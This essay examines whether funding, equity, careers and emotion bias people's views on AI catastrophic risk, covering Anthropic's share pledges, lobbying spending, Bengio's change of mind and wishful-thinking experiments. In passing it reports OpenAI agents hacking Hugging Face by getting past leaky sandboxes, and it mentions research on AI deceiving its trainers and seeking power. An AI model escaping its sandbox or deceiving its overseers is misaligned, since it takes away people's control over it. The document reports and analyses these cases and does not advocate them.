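Some evidence shows what happens to people in or near the field who aren't very worried. Mechanize's founders came from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, where they had worked while openly doubting the case for catastrophe. When they left to start the company, one forum commenter wrote that such groups should be more careful about whom they hire. The commenter also said that hiring people with different views helps counter bias, and objected to the founders using what they had learned to speed up AI. The anger was therefore mostly about the company, but someone with similar doubts who later applied to such a group might well have kept quiet about them.

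Funders sometimes pay for disagreement. In 2023, Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 in prizes for essays that could inform its views on AI, and one winner argued that an AI is less than 1% likely to deceive its trainers about its goals by default. Transformer's article on insularity is another example, since Coefficient is the publication's main funder. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked safety experts what big mistakes their community had made, and told them not to defer to other people's opinions.

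These examples show that the field does not punish all dissent, but they are weaker evidence about how dissent affects a career. A researcher needs a salary every year, which a single prize for a sceptical essay does not provide. Critics who say that the field should do its work better are also in a safer position than those who say that the work is unnecessary.

### Why the incentive doesn't always favour alarm

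The most alarmed people don't seem to have the most money, which suggests that funders don't simply reward alarm. Ahmed told Overthink that the people who want to stop AI development until proper safeguards exist are "not particularly well funded", and campaigners complain that research groups have plenty of money while lobbying groups struggle. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a partial exception, because Tallinn's priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI. But the organisation that runs its grants says it doesn't want to support work that would foreseeably inflame public debate.

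The career advice group 80,000 Hours, which has sent many people into the field, judges causes by how important, tractable and neglected they are. A danger has to look solvable to do well on that test. The belief most likely to attract funding may therefore be that AI is dangerous enough to need a large research programme and manageable enough for the programme to work. Yudkowsky's announcement that alignment research would not succeed in time contradicts the second part of that belief.

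Money from the labs could have the same effect. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged most of their wealth to charity, and Transformer estimated in March 2026 that the pledges could be worth $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient had ever given away. Woo writes in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that philanthropies are already talking to AI employees who may soon have money to give. Many of the nonprofits that could receive it also assess or criticise Anthropic.

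Some people in the field say this will soften their colleagues' criticism, or already has. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She has her own interest in the matter, and a funder might turn PauseAI down because it doubts that protests work. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, blames the popularity of mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what happens inside a model) on the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them.

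*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* makes a more careful argument. It compares the field to a research institute that tests drugs with money from the company that makes them. The drugs may be good and the researchers honest, but the funding makes it harder for the institute to report that a drug doesn't work. On this view, nonprofits that depend on Anthropic's wealth would find it harder to call for limits on Anthropic, even if the company were behaving well at the time.

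Others deny that they hold back. When critics on a forum suggested that Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees were too soft on the labs, an employee posted examples of staff and grantees criticising the labs in public. The employee called the examples a convenience sample, and they can't show how much criticism people kept to themselves. Muehlhauser, answering a similar charge, says he sounds less certain than Yudkowsky mainly because they disagree about how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technology, and less because of social pressure.

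The February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy addresses this conflict by requiring that outside reviewers have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on it, pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. Karnofsky co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders.

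Nonprofits differ on whether to accept money from AI companies and their staff. METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies or their executives and told Transformer that it had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Astralis refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. Epoch AI accepts money from large labs. As of March, the Center for AI Safety and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from lab employees.

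Coefficient said in October 2026 that when it invests in AI companies, it will by default donate the shares to a malaria charity so that its policy grants stay independent of the companies' success. The rule covers Coefficient's own shares but can do little about its staff's friendships with people at Anthropic.

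## The claim that pay and equity shape what lab staff believe

Lab employees have a more direct stake in their companies than the nonprofits hoping for employees' donations, because much of their pay is equity, meaning shares or share options whose value rises and falls with the company. The better version of the claim that this stake shapes their beliefs is that employees who think AI is dangerous still need a reason to keep building it, and believing that the world is better off because they work at the lab gives them that reason. The crudest version, that they persuade themselves AI is safe, fits badly with many of them saying in public that it might kill everyone.

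Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and quit around August 2026, thinks the company's founders and staff are sincerely altruistic. But *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* describes how people who believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good can come to see keeping it ahead as altruistic too, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic at first doubted whether it should try to make models more capable. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding up progress, and later came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable.

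Like Coxon, Zarkesh noticed that distrust of rivals helps staff justify racing, but did not fully appreciate "the extent of my own motivated reasoning" until after leaving.

This is one person's account, and people who quit also have a reason to believe they were right to leave. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with some expensive decisions too, including delaying its next big training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. The company probably wouldn't have made those decisions if its staff could talk themselves into anything that kept it ahead.

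Some of the labs' harshest critics doubt that money is the main explanation. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes the cynical argument that an OpenAI researcher who expects disaster may reason that Google would cause it anyway, so they might as well take the six- or seven-figure salary. The companion accepts some truth in this but calls it overdone. It gives more weight to a culture that has grown used to extreme risk, optimism about untested ideas, and people not quite feeling what they say they believe. An OpenAI employee wrote on a forum that for most people a job is just a job, and few have strong beliefs about where their work is heading.

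### How the equity works

Shares usually vest in stages, so employees come to own them only if they stay. Coxon told Axios that nothing vests at Anthropic in the first six months. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so labs sometimes arrange sales for their staff before a stock market listing, as OpenAI has done. Such a sale could shrink an employee's stake, but one Anthropic employee believed that many colleagues had used the proceeds to exercise more share options, partly to have more to give away later.

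Anthropic listed in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), many employees will become millionaires, but many cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

Anthropic also matches staff donations. According to the same employee, relatively early staff can pledge up to half their equity to charity, and the company adds three dollars for every dollar they give. For later staff, it matches donations one to one on up to a quarter of their equity. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate of $23 billion in staff pledges and $53 billion in matches. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the amount charities receive will depend on the share price.

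Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their equity, worth a combined $112 billion at the listing price. The company described the pledges in its October filing as voluntary and revocable. If the founders keep them, they will still have about $4 billion each on average. They will also keep control, because a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how to cast the founders' 50.1% of the vote (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The pledge would therefore remove much of a founder's financial reason to want Anthropic to win, but would leave the reason that comes from running it.

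Anthropic accepts that some of the people who judge it should not own any of it. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees who can elect most of its board as "financially disinterested", and its safety policy sets a similar requirement for outside reviewers. However, the company pays its own safety staff partly in shares.

### What a pledge to charity changes

Suppose an employee with $5 million in shares finds a flaw in a model and must decide whether to report it. If the flaw becomes public, the shares will lose a tenth of their value, so reporting it will cost her $500,000. If she has pledged half the shares to charity, she loses $250,000 and the charities lose the other $250,000. If the company has also promised to match her pledge three to one in shares, the charities are due $10 million in total and lose $1 million.

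| | Her own loss | Charities' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Half pledged, no match | $250,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Half pledged, three-to-one match | $250,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,250,000 |

The pledge halves her selfish reason for keeping quiet, but with the match it also gives her an unselfish reason four times as large. This matters if Kunda is right that people can believe what they want only when they can justify it. "I would lose $250,000" is an embarrassing argument for silence, and she would probably see through it. She could much more easily believe "A million dollars could save hundreds of lives, and the flaw is probably minor." But most people mind losing their own money more than they mind a charity losing some, so the pledge could still leave her less biased overall.

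The loss in this example is unusually large. A tenth of Anthropic's value at its listing was $150 billion, and very few flaws would cost that much. (The shares did fall 13% on their second day of trading, but during a general sell-off of AI stocks.) A test result that delays a product by two weeks might lower the price by a tenth of one percent, which would cost her $5,000. If there is a 60% chance that the flaw will come out anyway, keeping quiet saves her only $200,000 on average, even in the first row of the table. And if she can't sell until spring, she loses nothing if the price has recovered by then.

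Equity gives staff little reason to skew routine safety test results, but a strong reason to resist the rare decisions that would hold back the whole company, such as stopping development. If the danger is real, those are the decisions that matter most.

### The argument over Carlsmith's shares

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had written long reports on how AI might seek power and deceive its makers, took a job helping design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) said he would arrange his finances so he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value, but he still saw some risk that the shares would distort his judgment.

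A reader asked why he was taking the equity at all. The reader argued that anyone who evaluates a model should first make sure they won't lose a fortune by concluding that it is unsafe to train further or release. Ideally they would sell their other AI stocks too, but shares in their own employer are a bigger problem because their work can affect the price.

An Anthropic employee replied that owning shares barely affected their decisions. The employee had made a legally binding pledge of half their equity, and could not recall ever thinking about the value of their shares when arguing inside the company for something that would cost it money. They thought social surroundings were a much larger source of bias, and guessed that just choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco affects a person's views on these questions at least ten times as much as owning shares does.

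Another reader made the good objection that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the employee conceded that outsiders had no particular reason to take their word for it. The point about surroundings is harder to dismiss. Zarkesh's change of mind came during months of conversations with people outside Anthropic. After nearly two years at the company, Zarkesh had presumably earned some shares and may still have owned them. If so, talking to different people influenced Zarkesh more than any change in wealth did. But equity can still bias people even if their surroundings bias them more, and a third reader concluded that people in these jobs should refuse the shares and also plan for the social pressure. The two influences are also partly linked, because shares that vest over several years give people a reason to stay among the same colleagues.

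The employee also pointed out that colleagues plan to give far larger sums to similar causes, so an employee who cares about those causes wants Anthropic to succeed whether or not they own shares. On TechCrunch's figures, a 10% fall in the share price would cost charities about $7.6 billion in pledges and matches. This complicates the critics' remedy, because an evaluator with no shares would also know about that loss.

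Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He wrote that it might bias his judgment, or that he might see clearly what was best for the world and still prefer what was best for a shareholder. He thought a cash salary could also make someone reluctant to cause trouble. He weighed these concerns against what he could do with the money, including charitable uses, security, the freedom to change careers or pay for his own projects, helping his family and perhaps having children. He openly gave weight to his own interests.

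He was unsure what the general rule should be. If only safety staff had to refuse equity and got nothing in its place, their jobs would pay far less than jobs making models more capable, and good researchers who care about both safety and money might choose the capabilities jobs. Paying safety staff the same amount in cash would avoid this. He decided to accept the shares for now and give them up later if his role or the situation seemed to require it. The weakness of this plan is that he will be judging whether his own shares have become a problem. His openness about the plan helps a little, since colleagues and readers can now hold him to it.

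### People who gave up money

Some employees have accepted or risked large financial losses to leave or to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Alexander writes that this could have cost him $2 million in equity. In May of that year, OpenAI dropped the terms after press reports, and Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, but Kokotajlo could not have counted on that when he refused.

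OpenAI's terms affect what people say more than what they believe. A former employee who signs to keep their shares may be as worried as Kokotajlo, but the public won't hear about it. Wherever a lab uses such clauses, the former staff who speak in public will seem more content than former staff as a whole are.

When Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, he gave up shares that Alexander thinks were probably worth millions of dollars. He still owns equity in OpenAI, but his warning was about both companies and could have lowered the value of that equity. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. He would have left that out if he were trying to make his resignation look as justified as possible.

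These cases are good evidence that the people who left were sincere, and that equity doesn't keep everyone from leaving. They are much weaker evidence about the people who stayed, because those who leave are likely to be the most worried, the least interested in money, or already rich enough to do without it. Suppose a hundred employees are worried and five resign. Those five resignations would look the same whether equity had swayed all of the other ninety-five or none of them.

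People can stay at a lab and still believe in the danger. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes many former colleagues as terrified of the systems they are building. Hubinger, who was Benton's manager, stayed and said publicly that Coxon was right. He had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models were lucrative. That is evidence that money didn't create his fear, but it may still affect his view that Anthropic is the right place to act on it.

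A better test could be possible in spring 2027. If shares keep people at Anthropic, more of them should resign once they are free to sell. That alone would show only that money affects where people work. To find out whether it affects what they believe, someone would need to ask employees anonymously, before and after they sell, whether the world is better off because Anthropic exists. If those who sold most of their shares became more doubtful while colleagues who kept theirs did not, the critics would have a much stronger case.

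### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October 2026, Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies (Bengio, 2026)*, an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He argues that safety work inside the labs is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the labs' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that America must get to self-improving AI before China, and the claim he hears from each American company that only it would use the technology morally. Employees of different companies would probably disagree about which one to trust even if none of them were biased, since people tend to join the lab they already trust, but at most one company's claim can be true.

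Bengio says he made the same kind of mistake, which he calls "the trap of motivated reasoning". For years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He was not working for a frontier lab, so his case suggests that attachment to the work can bias someone's beliefs even without shares in a company. He now has an interest in what his readers decide, because he runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safe AI, and tells them it needs people like them.

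The best reply to Bengio is that the labs will probably keep building AI no matter who leaves. If the most careful employees resign, less careful people will replace them, and nobody at the lab will argue for a delay or notice an alarming test result. Benton reports that many safety researchers feel caught between being replaced and taking part in something terrible. Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Anthropic's decision to delay a training run suggests that a lab can sometimes choose caution, and it may be more likely to do so if some of its employees want it to.

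An employee with unvested shares would also like it to be true that staying does more good than leaving. It can still be correct, and it is more convincing for some jobs than for others. Someone who can delay a release, or whose warnings are taken seriously because they come from inside, may well do more good by staying. An engineer whose job is to make training faster has a much weaker case, because a careful engineer and a careless one would speed it up by about the same amount. Safety researchers also have alternatives that didn't exist ten years ago. Benton left to join METR, though METR can test the labs' unreleased models only while the labs give it access.

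## The claim that dismissing the risk protects businesses, careers and reputations

People who think the danger is slight also have something to protect. If AI can't cause a catastrophe, a chipmaker can sell to anyone who pays, a professor can be proud of decades of research, and a critic who called the danger hype was right. Some people who worry about the risk think these interests explain much of the disbelief. But executives, researchers and critics have such different stakes that good evidence of bias in one group is little evidence of bias in the others.

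### Chipmakers, founders and investors

Nvidia supplies the chips behind much of the AI industry's growth and is the most valuable company in the world. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has become the most prominent opponent of warnings about existential risk, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026). In September 2026, Huang told CBS there was "a 0% chance" that the world would end in 2030. He accepted that concerns about safety are legitimate (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*), but he thinks safety is mainly a job for engineers and that lawmakers should hold companies to existing laws before rushing to write new ones. Days later, he called predictions of doom "hurtful" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*).

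A slowdown in training new models would probably reduce Nvidia's orders, so Huang has an obvious interest in denying that the world needs one. But his estimate of a zero chance of extinction is less extreme than it sounds, because it covers only the years up to 2030. Someone who thinks extinction is quite possible by 2040 could agree that it is very unlikely by 2030. Evidence can't justify a probability of exactly zero, but people speak loosely in interviews, as lab employees do when they say 10% to mean that they don't know.

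Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that only weeks before the 0% remark, Huang had said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. Between the two remarks, Coxon's thread went viral and lab leaders called for a slowdown, so the timing is what we would expect if Huang hardened his tone to defend his sales. But the remarks don't contradict each other, because he could want a company that has lost control of its models to slow down and still expect the world to survive. Huang also told CBS that the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should".

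Huang said the warnings made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". That doesn't follow, because people can be sincere and wrong. He also accused the labs of wanting relief from laws they already face. He may be partly right, since rivals that agree to slow down together could break antitrust law, and Gold (2026) reported in October, in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, that the labs were thinking about antitrust. But Amodei has proposed that independent evaluators check the labs against common safety standards, which would add to the labs' obligations.

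Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a stake in a particular technical opinion. He told Forlini (2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*) that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun said the agents were doing what people had asked, and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them.

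According to Park's (2026) Korean news report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and argued against slowing development when he spoke in Seoul in October. He said today's AI doesn't understand the physical world well enough, and that robots will need an entirely new kind of system that predicts what to do next.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is trying to build such systems. It needs investors to believe that language models will hit a limit, and a technology about to hit a limit is unlikely to take over the world. But people usually found companies on ideas they already hold, so his opinion may have led him to start the company. His earlier statements can't fully settle whether his interests shaped his opinion, because Meta, his employer at the time, also had a stake in the question.

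Huang suspects the people he criticises of hidden motives, while LeCun calls Amodei "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei believes what he says.

Among investors, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have put the most money behind their position. Their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, owns part of OpenAI. According to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These are American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network's mission, quoted in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China to lead in AI.

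The network's mission is about regulation, and a person could support it while thinking AI is very dangerous. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is another of the network's biggest donors, and OpenAI's chief executive has warned of catastrophe. A donation is therefore good evidence of which laws the donor wants, but it is poor evidence of how likely the donor thinks an AI catastrophe is.

### What the industry spent on politics

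Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* reports that eight large technology companies spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025. That total covers every subject they lobbied on, including children's online safety and the future of TikTok. Bloomberg Government estimates that clients of all kinds paid lobbyists almost $130 million for AI-related work that year.

| Who paid | Sum | What for |
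|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29M in 2025 | Federal lobbying |
| Nvidia | $4.95M in 2025, up from $0.64M in 2024 | Federal lobbying |
| OpenAI | $2.99M in 2025 | Federal lobbying |
| Andreessen and Horowitz | $50M | Leading the Future, which wants light national rules that override state laws |
| Meta | $65M | State elections |
| Anthropic | $20M | Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stronger safeguards |

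The figure for state elections comes from *Meta Launches $65 Million Campaign Blitz to Reshape State AI Regulation*, which describes one Meta-funded group for Republicans and another for Democrats. Leading the Future's nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, runs advertisements about legislation and doesn't have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

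POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

He was wrong about that. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent more on lobbying than Nvidia in the second quarter. In the costliest AI contest of the midterm elections, a Democratic primary in New York, supporters of regulation spent nearly twice as much as opponents. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, while Public First, the network that Anthropic backs, spent about $15 million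 to help him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law and also campaigned on AI safety.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of what crypto and AI super PACs spent on competitive races went to candidates who lost. But winning seats may not be the main purpose. White told WYSU that the networks want to send a message to other candidates who might speak up for or against strict rules. In response, a politician may stop talking about catastrophe without becoming any less worried. That would make the sceptical camp look larger than it is, though Public First's money could make it look smaller.

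The White House may matter more than any single election. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order against state AI laws that gave the venture investor David Sacks a role in organising the legal challenge to them. According to Issue One, Sacks had sold some of his best-known technology holdings, but he and his firm still controlled more than 400 investments in AI-related companies. These investments gave him a conflict of interest because they could bias his judgment on a matter where others rely on it, even if he would have reached the same opinion without them.

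### Bengio and a life's work

Bengio, who according to TIME was never tempted by industry salaries, mentioned his own motivated reasoning only briefly in his open letter of October 2026. His *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023) gave a much fuller account.

In 2019 Bengio read an advance copy of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Bengio says he understood the argument but had not absorbed emotionally what it meant for him and his career. He kept feeling good about his research, "somehow looking the other way" from the possibility of catastrophe. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, while he kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately.

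When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures, and found some. Within a month or two its command of language had impressed him, and GPT-4 then showed progress on reasoning too. He had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but now estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He read more about safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

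He writes that accepting this was painful because most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful. He told TIME it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then learning you had been building a bomb.

Bengio's story fits Kunda's theory well. In 2019 he had a respectable reason to set the danger aside, which was that human-level AI was far off, and he could go on believing what suited him as long as that reason held. But an unbiased person could have acted the same way. Someone who expects a danger in a hundred years can sensibly work on something else, and should change his mind when the estimate drops to ten years. The main evidence that emotion delayed Bengio is his own memory of looking away, and people who have changed their minds often judge their former selves harshly.

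What Bengio describes resembles identity-protective cognition, the tendency to reject claims that threaten one's group or self-image. Kahan and his colleagues developed the idea to explain why people with different loyalties disagree about risks. A professor's opinion about AI has almost no effect on whether AI kills anyone, but a large effect on how she feels about her work and how her colleagues treat her. If she accepts the alarming claim, she is certain to suffer on both counts and gains nothing she would notice. She can therefore keep finding the counterarguments a little more convincing without ever deciding to. The same reasoning applies to a safety researcher whose friendships and self-respect depend on the danger being real.

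If professional identity biases researchers' judgment of AI risk, they should resist the claim most when their own field is to blame. Someone could test this by giving language-model researchers and robotics researchers two versions of the same argument about catastrophic risk, one in which language models cause the catastrophe and one in which robots do. If the researchers are biased in this way, each group would find the argument weaker when its own field was the cause. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

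### What researchers say about their colleagues

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left such labs, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviews were about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than the lab researchers, and saw more obstacles to it, while the lab researchers mostly saw a clear path.

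Several participants attributed this to university culture. One professor said that "skepticism is like a cultural thing in academia", where a person who isn't criticising seems not to know enough. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If students keep quiet for that reason, they are engaging in preference falsification, which means stating a view in public that differs from the one they hold in private. This would make universities sound more sceptical than they are, but it wouldn't show that anyone's beliefs had changed.

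The evidence about money is weaker. One participant said that academics can't talk about these questions "or we'll, lose funding or something", but this participant worked at a frontier lab. They were giving an outsider's impression of academia and comparing it with an employer that encourages such talk. Field and colleagues quote no academic who had lost a grant for discussing these questions.

The culture doesn't seem to determine everyone's views, either. The professor who described scepticism as cultural also said he saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

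Selection could produce much of the divide. Lab participants said that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs. If so, universities become more sceptical as believers leave, even if no professor changes their mind. Participants who were more sceptical said that labs answer to investors and gain by exaggerating what their systems can do. Lab researchers said they had watched the systems improve at first hand and had seen earlier objections fail.

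The 182 people Field and colleagues invited were not a random sample, and researchers who agree to spend an hour discussing intelligence explosions are probably more interested in the subject than most researchers. Ten of the 25 participants came through the authors' contacts or other participants' recommendations. The authors also have ties to the MATS training programme, so they too belong to one of the cultures they describe. The interviews are a good source for how researchers explain their colleagues' opinions, but they can't show how common each explanation is, or whether it is correct.

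### Critics with an audience

Some writers and academics have built an audience by arguing that companies oversell AI, or that talk of extinction hides the harm AI already does. If they came to think extinction likely, they would have to tell their readers that the people they had mocked were right.

Critics who dismiss the risk also have little to lose by holding firm. Their claim that AI won't kill everyone will look correct unless it does, and then nobody would be alive to criticize them. They risk their reputations much more with smaller claims, such as saying that AI will never manage some task, when it then does so a year later.

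Critics who care most about present harms have a further motive to dismiss the risk if they believe that alarm about extinction draws attention away from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect on readers in their survey experiments. These critics may therefore have less to lose than they fear, but the fear could still bias them.

It is hard to tell how much such incentives affect a real critic. Gary Marcus writes a newsletter about AI in which he often attacks the labs. In his reply to Coxon, Marcus says that "Doomers" are "fabulous" at getting publicity and funding, perhaps close to a billion dollars of it. He thinks they have made the frontier labs richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more whenever someone predicts extinction. (LeCun, who has to raise money himself, calls the same warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".)

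Marcus also defends Coxon against false rumours, including one that he had been an entry-level employee, and accepts that superintelligence will presumably come eventually. An author who only wanted to please readers hostile to the warnings could have left these points out.

Marcus's main objection doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, he argues, someone would still have to explain how it would kill every last human, and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. People worried about the risk can answer that nobody can predict the moves of a much cleverer opponent, just as a beginner can't say how a chess champion will win. That answer is fair, but it makes their claim harder to test. Marcus's objection also addresses only extinction, and an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone.

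### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics can accept that they have interests and still deny that those interests explain their doubt. Scientists are supposed to doubt claims that come without data, and Bengio himself concedes how little data there is. He writes that nobody has experience of machines cleverer than people, and that no mathematical model can predict how research and politics will develop over the next decade. A referee who rejected a paper on a new drug because it lacked a trial would be doing the job properly, and nobody would look for an emotional motive.

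Sceptics can also point to a long history of failed predictions. Researchers have been promising human-level machines within a generation since the 1950s. Doubt based on that record is a response to evidence, and it would be a mistake to call it identity-protective.

This evidence has weakened, because AI has recently done much that sceptics said it could not do. In Seoul, LeCun said that AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software. However, better abilities don't show that AI will escape control, so a sceptic who underestimated them could still be right about the danger.

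Bengio's memoir is also weak evidence about anyone else. He wrote it because he had changed his mind, and a researcher who carefully considered the argument in Russell's book and rejected it would have had no such story to tell. LeCun saw the same progress and remained unworried. Someone who left the safety field could probably write an equally honest memoir about ignoring doubts for the sake of friends and colleagues. Bengio doesn't claim to explain his colleagues' views, and he says his own thinking is probably still biased. He asks people with strong opinions on both sides to examine the emotions behind those opinions.

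The appeal to scientific norms works only for sceptics who apply those norms evenly. Before 2023, Bengio accepted that human-level AI was decades to centuries away, although nobody had good data for that either. Huang's estimate of zero has no more data behind it than a lab employee's estimate of 10%. Demanding a controlled experiment from people who predict disaster, but not from people who make reassuring forecasts, is a better sign of motivated reasoning than doubt alone.

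A norm may not settle what a government should do, even if it is applied evenly. Bengio recalls that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought there was about a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and that the conservative course was to play down the possibility. His colleague Leo Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume that it would happen and take precautions. Neither needed a hidden motive to disagree about what caution required at a probability of 10%.

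## Fear, hope and meaning as motives on both sides

Many people with strong opinions about AI risk, whether they fear extinction or dismiss it, have no shares, grants or reputation at stake. On one view, emotion explains their opinions, and it explains those of professionals better than money does. According to this view, people dismiss the danger because it frightens them or because they hope AI will cure their diseases, and people believe in it because it gives their lives a purpose.

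Fear is hard to use as an explanation because it can push a person either way. Someone who finds a lump may put off seeing a doctor or may check it every hour. If critics can say that a calm sceptic is in denial and that a worried researcher is panicking, fear could explain either view. To predict what someone will believe from their fear, critics would have to state in advance when fear leads to denial and when it leads to vigilance.

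### Waiting for an electric shock

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments that provide some of the best evidence that fear can cause denial. In one, 60 people in Amsterdam watched a striped pattern flash on a screen and said whether it leaned left or right, earning money for accuracy. Before each trial they learned which direction was dangerous. If the pattern leaned that way, they had a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within eight seconds, at a strength they had rated 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain.

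The participants' answers had no effect on the shock, so they had no reason to misreport what they saw. But they identified 72.3% of the safe patterns correctly and only 68.6% of the dangerous ones. The other experiments took place online and used money instead of shocks.

| Task | What was at stake | People | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tilted pattern | Electric shock | 60 | 4 points |
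| One tilted pattern | Losing money | 221 | 17 points |
| Eight tilted patterns in a row | Losing money | 426 | 4 points |
| Red and blue dots | Losing money | 407 | 8.5 points |
| One tilted pattern | Losing money | 300 | 14 points |
| One tilted pattern | Gaining money | 300 | 5 points the other way |

Across the first four experiments, accuracy averaged 78.1% for safe patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones. Since guessing would give 50%, the threat removed almost a third of people's advantage over guessing.

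Engelmann and colleagues had a simple model of how much people should deceive themselves:

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here W is the amount of wishful thinking, σ is how strongly a person feels dread, q is the chance that a dangerous pattern brings a shock, and Z is how bad the shock is. M is the prize for accuracy. λ is how hard it is to fool oneself, and it increases as the evidence gets clearer.

The experiments clearly supported only the part about evidence. Clearer patterns reduced wishful thinking in all four experiments that varied how clear the patterns were. Raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 made people more anxious, but not significantly more wishful. In the first three experiments, offering prizes up to 200 times larger for accuracy made people take longer and concentrate harder, but didn't make them less wishful.

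The dot task was different because effort could improve the evidence. Participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue. Among people who sometimes counted the dots, a bigger prize did reduce wishful thinking. The 36 people who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that people may be able to deceive themselves without difficulty up to some point and not at all beyond it, which resembles the limit Kunda set on motivated reasoning.

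Forecasts about AI are more like the hardest patterns than the dots, so rewarding frightened people for accuracy might not help much. But the experiments lasted about an hour, whereas people have had years to think about AI. Participants also differed consistently, and some leaned towards expecting the worst, so the same fear could make one person a sceptic and another an alarmist.

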